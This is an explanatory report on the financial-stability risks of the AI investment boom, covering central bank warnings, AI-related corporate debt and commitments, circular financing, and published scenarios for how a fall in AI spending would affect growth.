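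Britain may see more of the benefit later. It has the most planned data centers in Europe, and investors appear to have the money ready, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). But grid connections and workers are in short supply, and much of the spending would probably go on imported servers, as it does in the United States.

Fed officials have repeatedly blamed AI for some price increases, but in November the ECB and the Bank of England both attributed higher inflation to energy. The memory shortage presumably raises phone and laptop prices in Europe too, but most of the current boom, with its demand for electricity and construction workers, is in the United States.

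AI investment may already be raising interest rates in Europe. The Bank of England wrote in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that AI's demand for capital "may be contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates." If so, data centers in the United States could be raising the cost of mortgages in Britain. The evidence for this in Britain is thin, though. The bank attributes the rise in UK government bond yields mainly to higher expected policy rates, caused by energy prices and resilient growth. AI could account for some of that growth, but the bank doesn't separate out its contribution.

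### How the warnings changed

In the autumn of 2025, the warnings were mostly about share prices. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the UK financial system, described share prices as "stretched" on several measures and thought the risk of a sharp fall had increased. Two months later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) described them as "materially stretched," particularly for AI companies. US share prices were close to their highest relative to earnings since the dot-com bubble.

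The December report had already discussed debt, mainly by forecasting future borrowing. The FPC cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as loans and bonds. If share prices fell, lenders as well as shareholders could lose money.

By July 2026, the largest AI companies had sold more bonds in six months than in the whole of 2025. Analysts' forecasts of their capital expenditure in 2028 had risen since December from less than $600 billion to more than $1 trillion. The FPC still took some comfort from the "relatively modest" amount of AI debt outstanding at the start of the year, but thought potential risks were building rapidly.

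Bailey put the point more simply in the autumn, in remarks that Dina (2026) reported in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. By then the bank had counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued in 2026.

The November report shifts the focus again, from the amount of debt to the connections it creates, and describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much demand there would have been without the investment.

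Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The October figure of $450 billion was already higher, probably because it covers more borrowers or more kinds of debt. The bank also estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion.

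EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the $4 trillion includes debt, leases, guarantees, backup loans and promises to buy equipment, and doesn't represent expected losses. A promise to buy chips next year is partly next year's capital expenditure. It becomes dangerous if demand for AI falls and the company still has to pay.

The FPC's view of crowding out shifted more subtly. In July it found little evidence that AI borrowing was making it harder for other companies or governments to raise money, but warned that a long investment boom could push up real interest rates. In November it thought the boom might already be doing so. The later view is less reassuring but compatible with the earlier one, since a company can find plenty of lenders and still pay more for the loan.

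In July the FPC already considered it more likely that different weaknesses would cause trouble at the same time, but it emphasized the war, heavily indebted governments and borrowing by hedge funds. In November it added AI financing as a reason, because so many kinds of investors were now lending to the same industry.

In the week before the report, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value, then recovered part of it. According to the bank, some hedge funds made the swings worse by cutting their borrowing, but the effect on other markets was limited. This is mildly encouraging, but it is only limited evidence of what would happen in a longer fall, when AI companies might struggle to borrow and funds might have to sell government bonds to cover their losses.

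The ECB similarly warned in November 2025 about "persistently high valuations" and the possibility of disappointing earnings at AI companies (Channels TV's *ECB Warns Of Stretched AI Valuations, Sovereign Debt Risks*). But neither of the two special features in its *Financial Stability Review* that month was about AI. One covered US Treasuries and the dollar, and the other covered the links between banks and other financial firms.

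In May 2026 the ECB warned that private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, could become "a potential amplifier of stress" if funds lent much more to AI companies and the expected income didn't arrive. But when it simulated a severe global shock to private credit, it found that direct losses for euro area financial institutions would be "limited," according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Direct losses exclude damage from falling share prices or from frightened lenders refusing to make new loans, which could well be larger.

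By November 2026, much of the ECB's review dealt with AI, including separate analyses of how AI companies use debt and of the bonds that big technology companies sell in euros. Those bonds give European investors a direct stake in American data centers. The ECB pointed to "extreme market concentration" in US technology shares and warned that "a shift in the AI narrative" could cause prices to fall abruptly. It also drew parallels with the dot-com bubble (Euronews, *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble*, 2026).

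The ECB identified possible causes of such a shift, including trouble raising money and competition from cheaper AI models (The Brussels Times, *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*, 2026). Cheaper models could hurt investors while helping the European economy. If businesses can buy the same service for less, productivity may rise sooner, but companies that borrowed to build expensive data centers may earn too little to repay their lenders.

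Households would bear some of the losses. In a speech two days before the review, Vujčić said that euro area investment funds have bought many more AI shares and bonds in recent years, and that people have put a growing share of their savings into those funds (The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026)). Banks have little direct exposure, but they lend to and borrow from funds that have more.

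### Spillovers to government debt

The Bank of England's July report also traces a route from AI to government finances. Investors expect AI to make economies grow faster, which would make public debt easier to carry. If they stopped believing this, they might demand higher interest from governments that already owe a lot. The arithmetic is

yearly change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − GDP growth) × debt ratio + primary deficit

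The debt ratio is government debt as a share of GDP. GDP growth here includes inflation. The primary deficit is the deficit before interest payments, also as a share of GDP. The next table uses invented figures for a government that owes 100 percent of GDP and has no primary deficit.

| | Interest rate | GDP growth | Yearly change in debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI boom | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
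| AI raises growth and interest rates | 4.3% | 4.5% | −0.2 points |
| AI raises interest rates only | 4.3% | 4.0% | +0.3 points |

The bottom row applies if AI disappoints everywhere but interest rates stay high. It could also apply to a country that is slow to adopt AI, even if AI is a great success in the United States, because the higher interest rates would reach that country before the growth did. Countries like France and Britain have reason to worry about this second case, which could happen without a crash.

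Such changes build up slowly, because a government pays the new rate only on new or refinanced debt. The FPC notes that governments have been borrowing for shorter periods, so higher rates now affect their budgets sooner. A sudden loss of confidence could push up bond yields much sooner than one would expect from the arithmetic alone.

### Why the banks differ

All these banks see AI investment as supporting growth in 2026. They disagree about the facts much less than their statements suggest. Most of the differences between the statements come from what each country sells and each document's purpose.

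AI investment adds more to growth in economies that are more exposed to it. Taiwan and South Korea make the equipment. Japan makes some of it, but expensive energy has hurt its economy. Britain and the euro area gain mainly through confidence, services and trade with faster-growing economies. The Bank of Korea can estimate the contribution of IT manufacturing because statisticians measure it every month. Bailey offered no number for AI's effect on British business services, presumably because it is harder to measure.

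A country's exposure to AI doesn't explain the warnings nearly as well. Taiwan's central bank sounds no more worried than the Bank of England, even though a fall in AI investment would hit Taiwan's exports as well as its stock market. British share indexes contain few AI companies. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee worries mainly because American shares make up about half the value of the world's stock markets, AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, and a fall in these markets would affect London as a large financial center.

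The Korean and Taiwanese numbers come from forecasts, which show what each bank considers most likely, while the British and European warnings come from stability reports, which describe what could go wrong. A bank can reasonably expect AI to raise growth next year and also warn of a crash. Bailey did both in his Zurich lecture, where he added that investors may be counting on gains that come late or never.

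Taiwan's central bank has treated the country's dependence on technology as a question of balance rather than a financial risk. In June it acknowledged that technology was still the main source of growth and pointed to signs of recovery in exports from traditional industries, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's central bank downplays unbalanced economic growth fears* (2026). A recovery in those industries would spread the benefits of growth more widely, but it would have to be very large to replace the server orders if American companies stopped increasing them.

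## Concentration and debt in AI investment

A few companies account for most AI investment, and in 2026 they and their partners began borrowing heavily to pay for it. In its *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, 2026, the Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new AI-related debt by October. It also counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that seven large technology companies don't report as debt. Most of the $3 trillion is for buildings, chips and power that these companies expect to use, so the likely losses are far smaller. The harder problem is that outsiders can't easily tell who would bear the losses if demand for AI fell short of expectations.

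### Three kinds of concentration

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. That is more than 90 percent of what Melissa Otto expects all technology companies to spend, if the two figures cover similar spending. One company's budget can therefore affect national growth. Amazon is spending about $92 billion more than in 2025. If half of the increase is AI investment in the United States, that investment would add about 0.15 percentage points to US growth before subtracting imports.

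The stock market is concentrated too. The Bank of England estimates that AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500. If their shares fell by 30 percent and all other shares held steady, the index would fall by about 15 percent. People who own index funds may have more of their savings in AI than they realize.

It is harder to measure how far future revenue depends on a few customers, because a cloud company's total sales don't show how much comes from a handful of AI developers. Guarantees partly show this dependence. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio where OpenAI is to be the tenant. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), a small advisory firm, calculates in its newsletter *How to Read an AI Headline* that this brought the seven companies' guarantees for others to $220 billion, which means that one customer's campus accounts for nearly half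 of the total.

The same companies often appear in all three roles. Amazon and Alphabet are among the biggest spenders on AI and the most valuable companies in the S&P 500. They also own stakes in the AI developer Anthropic, which buys computing power from both. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Amazon and Alphabet could lose revenue and part of their investment at the same time, and their own shares would probably fall.

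### What the Fed's figures cover

The November report has a section on borrowing for data centers, which none of the previous five editions had, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Fed calls AI "advanced computing" when it discusses this debt. It uses President Trump's term, "super intelligence," when it discusses share prices, as *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值* (2026), by the Chinese news service 财联社, points out.

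| Figure | What it covers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Over $680 billion | New AI-related debt in 2026, by October | Doesn't subtract old debt that borrowers repaid |
| About 31% | AI's share of new debt from nonfinancial companies with good credit ratings, 2026 | A share of new borrowing, not of all existing debt |
| Over $1.1 trillion | AI-related debt outstanding in public markets, October 2026 | Leaves out private loans |
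| Over $800 billion | Debt on the balance sheets of seven companies | Includes debt unrelated to AI |
| Over $3 trillion | The same companies' future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees | A maximum, and not comparable with debt |
| Close to $1 trillion | The largest US banks' exposure to companies and funds involved in AI finance | Not an estimate of losses |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Adding the rows together would count a lot of debt more than once. For example, a bond that Oracle sold in June 2026 belongs in each of the first four rows.

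Borrowing has grown very quickly. Companies issued $130 billion of AI-related debt in 2023, when AI's share of new debt from highly rated nonfinancial companies was less than 6 percent. Much of the $1.1 trillion outstanding must be less than a year old, so lenders have little experience of how these borrowers cope with a downturn.

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' AI bonds make up about 8 percent of bonds from highly rated companies, well below the Fed's 31 percent, but the two banks are measuring against different markets. The Bank of England's $305 billion of bonds implies a market of about $3.8 trillion, while the Fed's market can't be larger than about $2.2 trillion, even if all $680 billion belongs in it. The Fed leaves out financial companies and counts AI borrowers other than hyperscalers, which probably explains most of the difference.

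Sources differ on when the seven companies' debt would pass $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already done so by the middle of 2026, but Fed governor Michael Barr said in a speech in Milan on November 16 that he expected it to happen by the end of the year. Barr's version is probably more reliable, since Lichtenberg quotes it directly.

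### What makes up the $3 trillion

An off-balance-sheet commitment is a future obligation, such as a signed lease or a guarantee, that a company doesn't report as debt. The Fed divides the seven companies' commitments into more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started and more than $2 trillion of contracts and guarantees. Many of the contracts are "take-or-pay," which means the buyer must pay even if it no longer wants the goods.

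Cape Fear Advisors went through the companies' filings from around the end of June to find what the total contains:

| Commitment | $ billion | Share of total | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases that haven't started | 1,140 | 36% | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | 1,930 | 61% | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | 115 | 4% | Alphabet, $51 billion |

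This comes to about $3.2 trillion, slightly more than the $3.07 trillion that the firm reads off the Fed's chart. The totals are close enough to trust the proportions, although the Fed hasn't said which contracts it counted. 财联社 describes the $3 trillion as leases and guarantees alone, which makes the companies' support for weaker businesses look much larger than it is. Guarantees are only about 7 percent of the total, even including Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came after these filings.

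A company that pays for a lease or an order gets something in return, so it loses money only if the building or chips turn out to be worth less than it agreed to pay. If all $3 trillion of leases and orders were worth a fifth less, the loss would be serious, at about $600 billion, but spread over many years.

The total also adds up payments due over decades at face value. The usual way to compare future payments with debt is to discount them:

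present value = payment ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years until it is due

A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion in the Fed's figure, but its present value at an interest rate of 6 percent is $9.7 billion.

Some of the contracts may cover the same chips. Nvidia has $279 billion of commitments for supplies and manufacturing capacity, partly to make chips that other companies among the seven have promised to buy. Alphabet's $707 billion also includes contracts for energy and for content, which has no obvious connection with data centers.

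The companies' commitments are growing faster than their recorded debt, as Barr noted in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Debt alone therefore understates how quickly they are committing to future AI spending.

### How one data center's losses would spread

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to build a $10 billion data center, with $4 billion for the building and $6 billion for chips.

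1. The developer sets up a special purpose entity, a separate company that owns only this project. If the project fails, lenders can't claim the developer's other assets.
2. The developer puts in $1 billion, and the new company borrows $9 billion. Senior lenders, who have first claim on any money, provide $7 billion. Other lenders provide $2 billion at a higher interest rate because they take more risk.
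3. A hyperscaler signs a five-year lease at $1.6 billion a year. Lenders accept the deal because they trust the hyperscaler to pay.
4. A chip maker guarantees that the chips will be worth at least $1 billion when the lease ends.
5. The rent pays the interest and $1 billion of senior debt each year. That leaves $4 billion of debt after five years, which the developer plans to repay by selling the building and the chips for $5 billion.

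If demand for AI falls short, the hyperscaler earns only half as much from the servers as it pays in rent, and after five years the building is worth $3.2 billion and the chips $0.2 billion. The last column of the table shows a worse case, in which a small AI company signs the lease instead of the hyperscaler and goes bankrupt after two years. The building then sells for $2.5 billion and the chips for $2 billion, and the guarantee doesn't pay because it covers only the end of the lease.

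| Loss, $ billion | Hyperscaler, with chip guarantee | Hyperscaler, no guarantee | Small tenant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 4.0 | 4.0 | Bankrupt |
| Chip maker | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Riskier lenders | 0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Senior lenders | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The hyperscaler loses the most in the first two cases, even though it borrowed nothing. Lenders do well as long as a strong company keeps paying rent, and the chip guarantee protects them from the remaining loss. They do much worse when the tenant is weak. In practice, chip makers often give these guarantees to help smaller AI companies buy chips, so it matters a lot exactly when a guarantee pays.

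Meta has two of these roles at its campus in Louisiana. It will pay the rent and has also guaranteed what the buildings will be worth at the end of the lease, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it doesn't consider payment probable. Meta may well be right, but it is most likely to leave when it needs less computing power, and other companies might not want the buildings then either.

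The Ohio guarantee covers the tenant, OpenAI, instead of the chips. Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses certain payments. The guarantee takes effect as each lease starts, and the maximum payout declines over 20 years. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could owe a large sum just as it lost one of its main sources of demand.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI company, which spends the $10 billion on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit before other costs. Overall, it has $3 billion less cash and owns shares of uncertain value.

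This is fine if the AI company uses the chips to build a profitable business. If the company fails, the chip maker's earlier revenue will have been a poor guide to what customers would buy with their own money.

Circular financing can keep investment going for longer than customers' demand justifies, which would make a later fall larger. It doesn't create imaginary GDP, because buying shares isn't part of GDP and the national accounts record investment only when a company buys actual servers.

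The Fed sees advantages as well as dangers. In a downturn, large companies with money to spare could absorb losses that would otherwise hit weaker firms and their lenders, according to *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. But this support also means that the large companies could lose much more than their recorded debts suggest. In the invented data center example, the lenders lose so little because the hyperscaler loses $4 billion.

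### Banks, insurers and private lenders

High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier debt from these deals. Business development companies are investment funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses, and are part of the private credit industry that the ECB also warned about.

Some of these investors were already under strain. Prices of business development companies had recently fallen, according to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*, a summary of the Fed's report by 樊 (2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Investors were taking out more money than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. Borrowing by the largest life insurers was high by historical standards, and hedge funds were borrowing more relative to their own money than at any time since the data began in 2013. None of this is necessarily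 due to AI, but investors under strain are less able to absorb a new loss.

The largest banks mostly face less risk. Their exposure of close to $1 trillion includes large technology companies, data center developers, special purpose entities, private credit funds and utilities. A bank that lends to Microsoft has little reason to worry about repayment. A loan to a utility may pay for power lines that homes will use even if a data center closes. Loans to private credit funds also have some protection. If a fund borrows half the money it lends, the loans it has made must lose half their value before the bank loses anything.

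A 5 percent loss on the $1 trillion would cost banks about $50 billion. The Fed includes these exposures in its annual stress test, which checks whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The test is less informative about life insurers and private funds because it isn't designed to measure their losses.

Barr's main concern was that investors can't see where the risk is. In his Milan speech, which Lichtenberg quotes, he warned that opaque financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts." Investors who don't know which funds hold bad loans may withdraw their money from all of them. The funds then have to sell good assets or stop lending, and the damage can spread well beyond the original losses.

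The economist Joao Gomes had complained in August that the Fed didn't know enough about this. In *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, Gomes (2026) called for better data on private lenders and on how losses would spread. He also argued that financial stability should at times take precedence over inflation and employment, and that raising rates in response to every price increase from the AI boom could sacrifice future productivity. The November report partly addresses his complaint by adding up the large companies' commitments, but Barr's warning suggests that the Fed still can't trace many of the risks to whoever would ultimately bear them.

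### A year of Fed warnings

In November 2025 the Fed's concern about AI was mainly about investors' mood. Its *Financial Stability Report* that month listed AI sentiment as an emerging risk, though policy uncertainty still ranked first, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025). Fed governor Lisa Cook warned in a speech the same month that large falls in asset prices had become more likely. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson cautioned that a sudden loss of optimism about AI could tighten financial conditions, as Orrick's *Fed vice chair highlights AI’s economic potential and financial stability risks* (2025) reports.

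Attention then moved to debt. At the January 2026 FOMC meeting, officials raised concerns about AI companies raising money in opaque private markets. By November, borrowing had grown enough for the Fed to give it a separate section. According to 信報, the Fed also described AI investment as an important source of US growth in 2026, and warned that disappointing profits could lower share prices, make credit harder to get and reduce investment.

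The New York Fed surveys banks, investment funds and other market contacts about which shocks could threaten financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months, and their answers show the same rise in concern. The autumn 2025 figure is from WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), an article from an accountants' association, and the numbers of people are calculated from the percentages.

| Survey | Named AI as a risk | People |
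|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 30% | about 7 of 23 |
| Spring 2026, published in May | 50% | 10 of 20 |
| Autumn 2026 | 87% | 20 of 23 |

The survey measures how many people are concerned about a risk, not how likely they think it is. Respondents could name an AI crash as a risk whether they thought it had a 5 percent or a 50 percent chance of happening. The survey includes so few people that ten more naming it is enough to raise the figure from 50 percent to 87 percent. The Fed doesn't present the answers as its own view.

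The "AI" category also covered several worries. Some respondents meant complex financing or a fall in share prices after weak profits, while others meant cyberattacks that use AI, which have little to do with data center spending. In a separate category, 52 percent named a broad fall in the prices of risky assets. The survey took place in September and October.

### Reasons for reassurance

Banks are in the strongest position. The Fed calls the banking system sound and resilient, and capital ratios are reportedly close to record highs. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before they reach depositors or other lenders. But banks still have large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets, and these would grow if long-term interest rates rose further.

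Total business debt is also less alarming than AI debt, because it has continued to fall slowly as a share of GDP despite AI companies' new borrowing. But it is still in the top quarter of its historical range. Technology companies with good credit ratings issued most of the $680 billion of AI debt.

Rising profits support share prices. Investors often compare the price of a share with the earnings they expect over the next year. If a share rises from $100 to $120 while its expected earnings rise from $4 to $5, this ratio falls from 25 to 24, so the share has become slightly cheaper relative to earnings. Over the past year, the S&P 500 also rose by less than its expected earnings, so its ratio fell. The ratio is still above its historical median, and the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds is unusually low.

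Those profits depend partly on the investment boom, though. When a hyperscaler buys $6 billion of servers, the suppliers record the sale immediately, while the hyperscaler spreads the cost over about six years. If the suppliers earn 70 percent on the sale, they report $4.2 billion of profit and the hyperscaler reports $1 billion of expense in the first year. Their combined profits rise by $3.2 billion before the servers have generated any revenue. In each of the next five years, the hyperscaler reports another $1 billion of expense and the suppliers have no profit from that sale. Rising investment therefore makes the industry's current profits look better than they would if spending leveled off.

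Hyperscalers' strong cash flow is the best reason to think they can meet their commitments. It let them borrow relatively little until 2026 while investing at a pace that may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom. A company that pays for data centers out of profits can cancel next year's plans without defaulting.

That protection is weakening because the companies plan to spend more than they can fund themselves. Morgan Stanley, which Gomes cites, expects nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, about half of it financed from outside the companies. A paper by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, described in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, averaging 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. Spending on that scale would require lenders to remain confident in AI for years.

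## What a fall in AI investment would do to growth

If companies cut AI investment and nothing else changed, the US economy would probably slow down but keep growing, because much of the cut would fall on imports. The published scenarios that end in a US recession also assume that share prices fall by 20 to 35 percent, which makes households spend less. In those scenarios the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates, which is a harder decision when inflation is well above the Fed's target.

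### The arithmetic of a slowdown

The table shows what AI investment would contribute to growth, in percentage points, if it were 2 percent of GDP and half of it were spent on imported equipment.

| Illustrative case | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment grows 40% | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| It stops growing | 0 | 0 |
| It falls 30% | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Going from the top row to the bottom row lowers growth by 1.4 percentage points before subtracting imports and by 0.7 points after. Imports fall along with AI investment, which makes the drop in growth smaller, just as rising imports made the earlier boost smaller.

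The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts US growth of 2.3 percent in 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). A loss of 0.7 points would reduce that to 1.6 percent, which is slow but not a recession. Growth may fall by less than this, because the forecast already assumes that the AI boom will moderate, as Kurtenbach notes in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

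A given percentage fall in AI investment reduces growth more the longer the boom has lasted. After another year of 40 percent growth, AI investment would be about 2.7 percent of GDP. A 30 percent fall would then subtract 0.8 points from GDP growth, or 0.4 points after accounting for imports.

The direct loss also depends on what companies cancel. Canceling servers would mostly hurt foreign suppliers, while American builders would lose work if companies canceled data centers. But data center construction was running at only about $45 billion a year in early 2026, or 0.15 percent of GDP, so even a complete halt would directly reduce GDP only slightly. Most of the other American output is software, and ordinary businesses would keep buying much of it, so the direct loss could easily be smaller than the table shows.

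In *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026), Menzie Chinn thinks the end of the boom would have little net effect on GDP if investment and imports have similar multipliers. He is more worried about share prices.

### How slower demand becomes falling investment

AI investment could fall even while customers were buying more AI services. Companies buy servers either to replace old ones or to add capacity:

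investment = replacement + expansion

In this invented example, a sixth of the equipment needs replacing each year. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Growth in demand for computing | Equipment at start | Replacement | Expansion | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 167 | 500 | 667 |
| 2, if the boom continues | 50% | 1,500 | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 2, if demand slows | 20% | 1,500 | 250 | 300 | 550 |

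In the last row, customers want 20 percent more computing than a year earlier, but investment is 18 percent lower. In practice, replacing old equipment would support investment even less, because most of the equipment is new. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion in 2024, a third of what they plan to spend in 2026. If servers last six years, the 2024 purchases don't need replacing until 2030.

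Dario Perkins, a strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, argues that slower growth in spending would be enough to end the boom. He notes that one AI company's investment is another's revenue, so suppliers' sales suffer as soon as spending levels off. *AI崩盘终极推演* (2026), an account of his report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that revenue from customers outside the industry had hardly risen as a share of the industry's total.

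### Share prices, loans, jobs and taxes

The arithmetic above leaves out households, who would feel poorer if AI shares fell. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), an Atlanta Fed paper, projects substantial declines in US consumption if the S&P 500 falls by 25, 35 or 50 percent.

A rough version of that calculation needs two numbers. American households owned $55.1 trillion of shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to *惠誉评级压力情景显示AI市场崩盘或致美股半年跌35%* (2026), which the Chinese site 金融界 labels as AI-generated. Estimates of how much spending changes for each dollar change in share wealth range from two to five cents, and Chinn uses 2.7 cents. The table shows the eventual loss of spending as a share of a $30 trillion economy.

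| Fall in share prices | 2 cents per dollar | 2.7 cents | 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 35% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.6% |

GDP would lose less than this in the first year, because households take time to adjust and some of what they stop buying is imported. But most of these numbers are several times the 0.3 points that a 30 percent cut in AI investment would subtract after accounting for imports. Small falls in share prices are much less dangerous. Chinn considers a $3 trillion drop in the fourth quarter of 2026, which at 2.7 cents per dollar would lower spending by about $80 billion, or 0.3 percent of GDP. Consumption had grown 2.5 percent over the previous year, so he doesn't expect this alone to make the economy shrink. He adds that a disorderly fall would also lower spending by making people more uncertain, and he doesn't claim to know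 what the outcome would be.

Lenders would lose far less than shareholders. Perkins expects $125 to $190 billion of credit losses, compared with a fall of about $20 trillion in the value of US shares, 财联社 reports. He expects defaults mainly among smaller cloud companies and independent AI developers. But a dollar of loan losses can do more damage than a dollar of shareholder losses, because a lender that has lost money may refuse loans to unrelated businesses. Stefano Scarpetta, chief economist of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warns that refinancing trouble and defaults could spread to private credit and banks, according to 财联社.

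Perkins also expects about 800,000 jobs connected with building data centers to disappear. That is about 0.5 percent of the US labor force, so the unemployment rate would rise by about half a percentage point if none of those workers found other jobs. Many probably would find work, since other builders have complained of labor shortages, but an electrician at a rural data center may have to move for it.

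The federal government would collect less tax. Federal taxes come to roughly 17 percent of GDP, so if a bust left GDP 1.5 percent lower, or $450 billion, receipts would fall by about $75 billion. Lower capital gains would reduce receipts further. Corporate taxes might fall less at first, because US companies can deduct the full cost of a server in the year they install it, so buying fewer servers raises their taxable profit.

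Some side effects of the boom would reverse, which would help growth. Mortgage rates and chip prices would probably fall, and home builders could hire more easily. In the earlier middle estimate, AI was reducing growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year through lost housing and other investment, and it would take time to regain that growth.

### The published scenarios

The IMF has published two scenarios in which AI disappoints. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) describes the first, from October 2025. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the second, from October 2026. Bloomberg Economics ran its own scenario in June 2026 using SHOK, its model of the world economy, 凤凰网 reported in November. The rating agency Fitch published a stress scenario in September. The News International's *OECD flags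 two major threats to the world's economy* (2026) reports that the OECD published a scenario on December 4 that combines an AI-driven fall in share prices with expensive energy.

| Scenario | Assumed shock | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | | GDP 0.4% lower |
| Bloomberg Economics, June 2026 | S&P 500 down 20%, more uncertainty, costlier credit, pause in data center building | 2027 growth 1.5 points lower, with two quarters of contraction | GDP 1.3% lower in the first year |
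| Fitch, September 2026 | US shares down 35% in six months, foreign shares down 15%, sharp fall in AI investment | GDP falls 0.6% in 2027 | Growth below 1% |
| IMF, October 2026 | AI or its profits disappoint; US investment, Asian exports, share prices and the dollar fall | | 2028 growth up to 1.3 points lower |
| TS Lombard, October 2026 | S&P 500 down 30%, technology shares down 40%, AI investment plunges | GDP about 2 points lower, mild recession | |
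| OECD, December 2026 | Persistently high energy prices, fall in share prices, higher risk premiums | | Growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |

None of these scenarios is a forecast. Fitch stresses that it does not expect its scenario to happen, and the IMF does not say which of its scenarios is most likely.

Estimates for the United States differ mostly because they assume shocks of different sizes. For every 10 percent fall in share prices, growth is lower by about 0.75 percentage points in Bloomberg's scenario, 0.7 in TS Lombard's and 0.85 in Fitch's. The Fitch figure assumes that US growth would otherwise have been 2.3 or 2.4 percent in 2027, as the IMF and OECD expect. Share prices may not account for the whole loss, because the scenarios with larger falls in share prices also have larger cuts in investment. Business investment falls by more than 6 percent in Fitch's scenario,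 and US investment falls by 3 percent in Bloomberg's.

Two effects add up to Bloomberg's estimate of a 1.5-point loss. If share prices fall 20 percent and people spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose, consumption falls by about 1 percent of GDP. US fixed investment is somewhat more than a sixth of GDP, so a 3 percent drop in it takes off another 0.5 percent. Share prices therefore account for two-thirds of the loss. This calculation leaves out a fall in imports, which would make the loss smaller, and higher uncertainty, which would make it larger.

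TS Lombard's estimate of 2 points looks high for the direct effect of lower AI investment, which is how 华尔街见闻 presents it. The report puts US technology companies' AI spending at about $1 trillion a year, or 3.3 percent of GDP. If half of that goes on imports, stopping all of it would directly reduce GDP by only about 1.7 percent. The estimate must therefore include effects on other spending or not subtract imports.

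The scenarios differ more about the rest of the world. In Bloomberg's simulation, Taiwan loses about 4 percent of GDP and South Korea more than 2 percent, but together that is less than $100 billion of the world's $1.6 trillion loss. The United States loses about $450 billion. The remaining $1 trillion or so falls on countries that mostly don't make AI chips and equals roughly 1.2 percent of their GDP. Fitch expects China and the euro area to lose only about 0.8 percentage points each, although it assumes a fall in US share prices nearly twice as large as Bloomberg's. Bloomberg must be assuming that fear spreads between countries much more easily.

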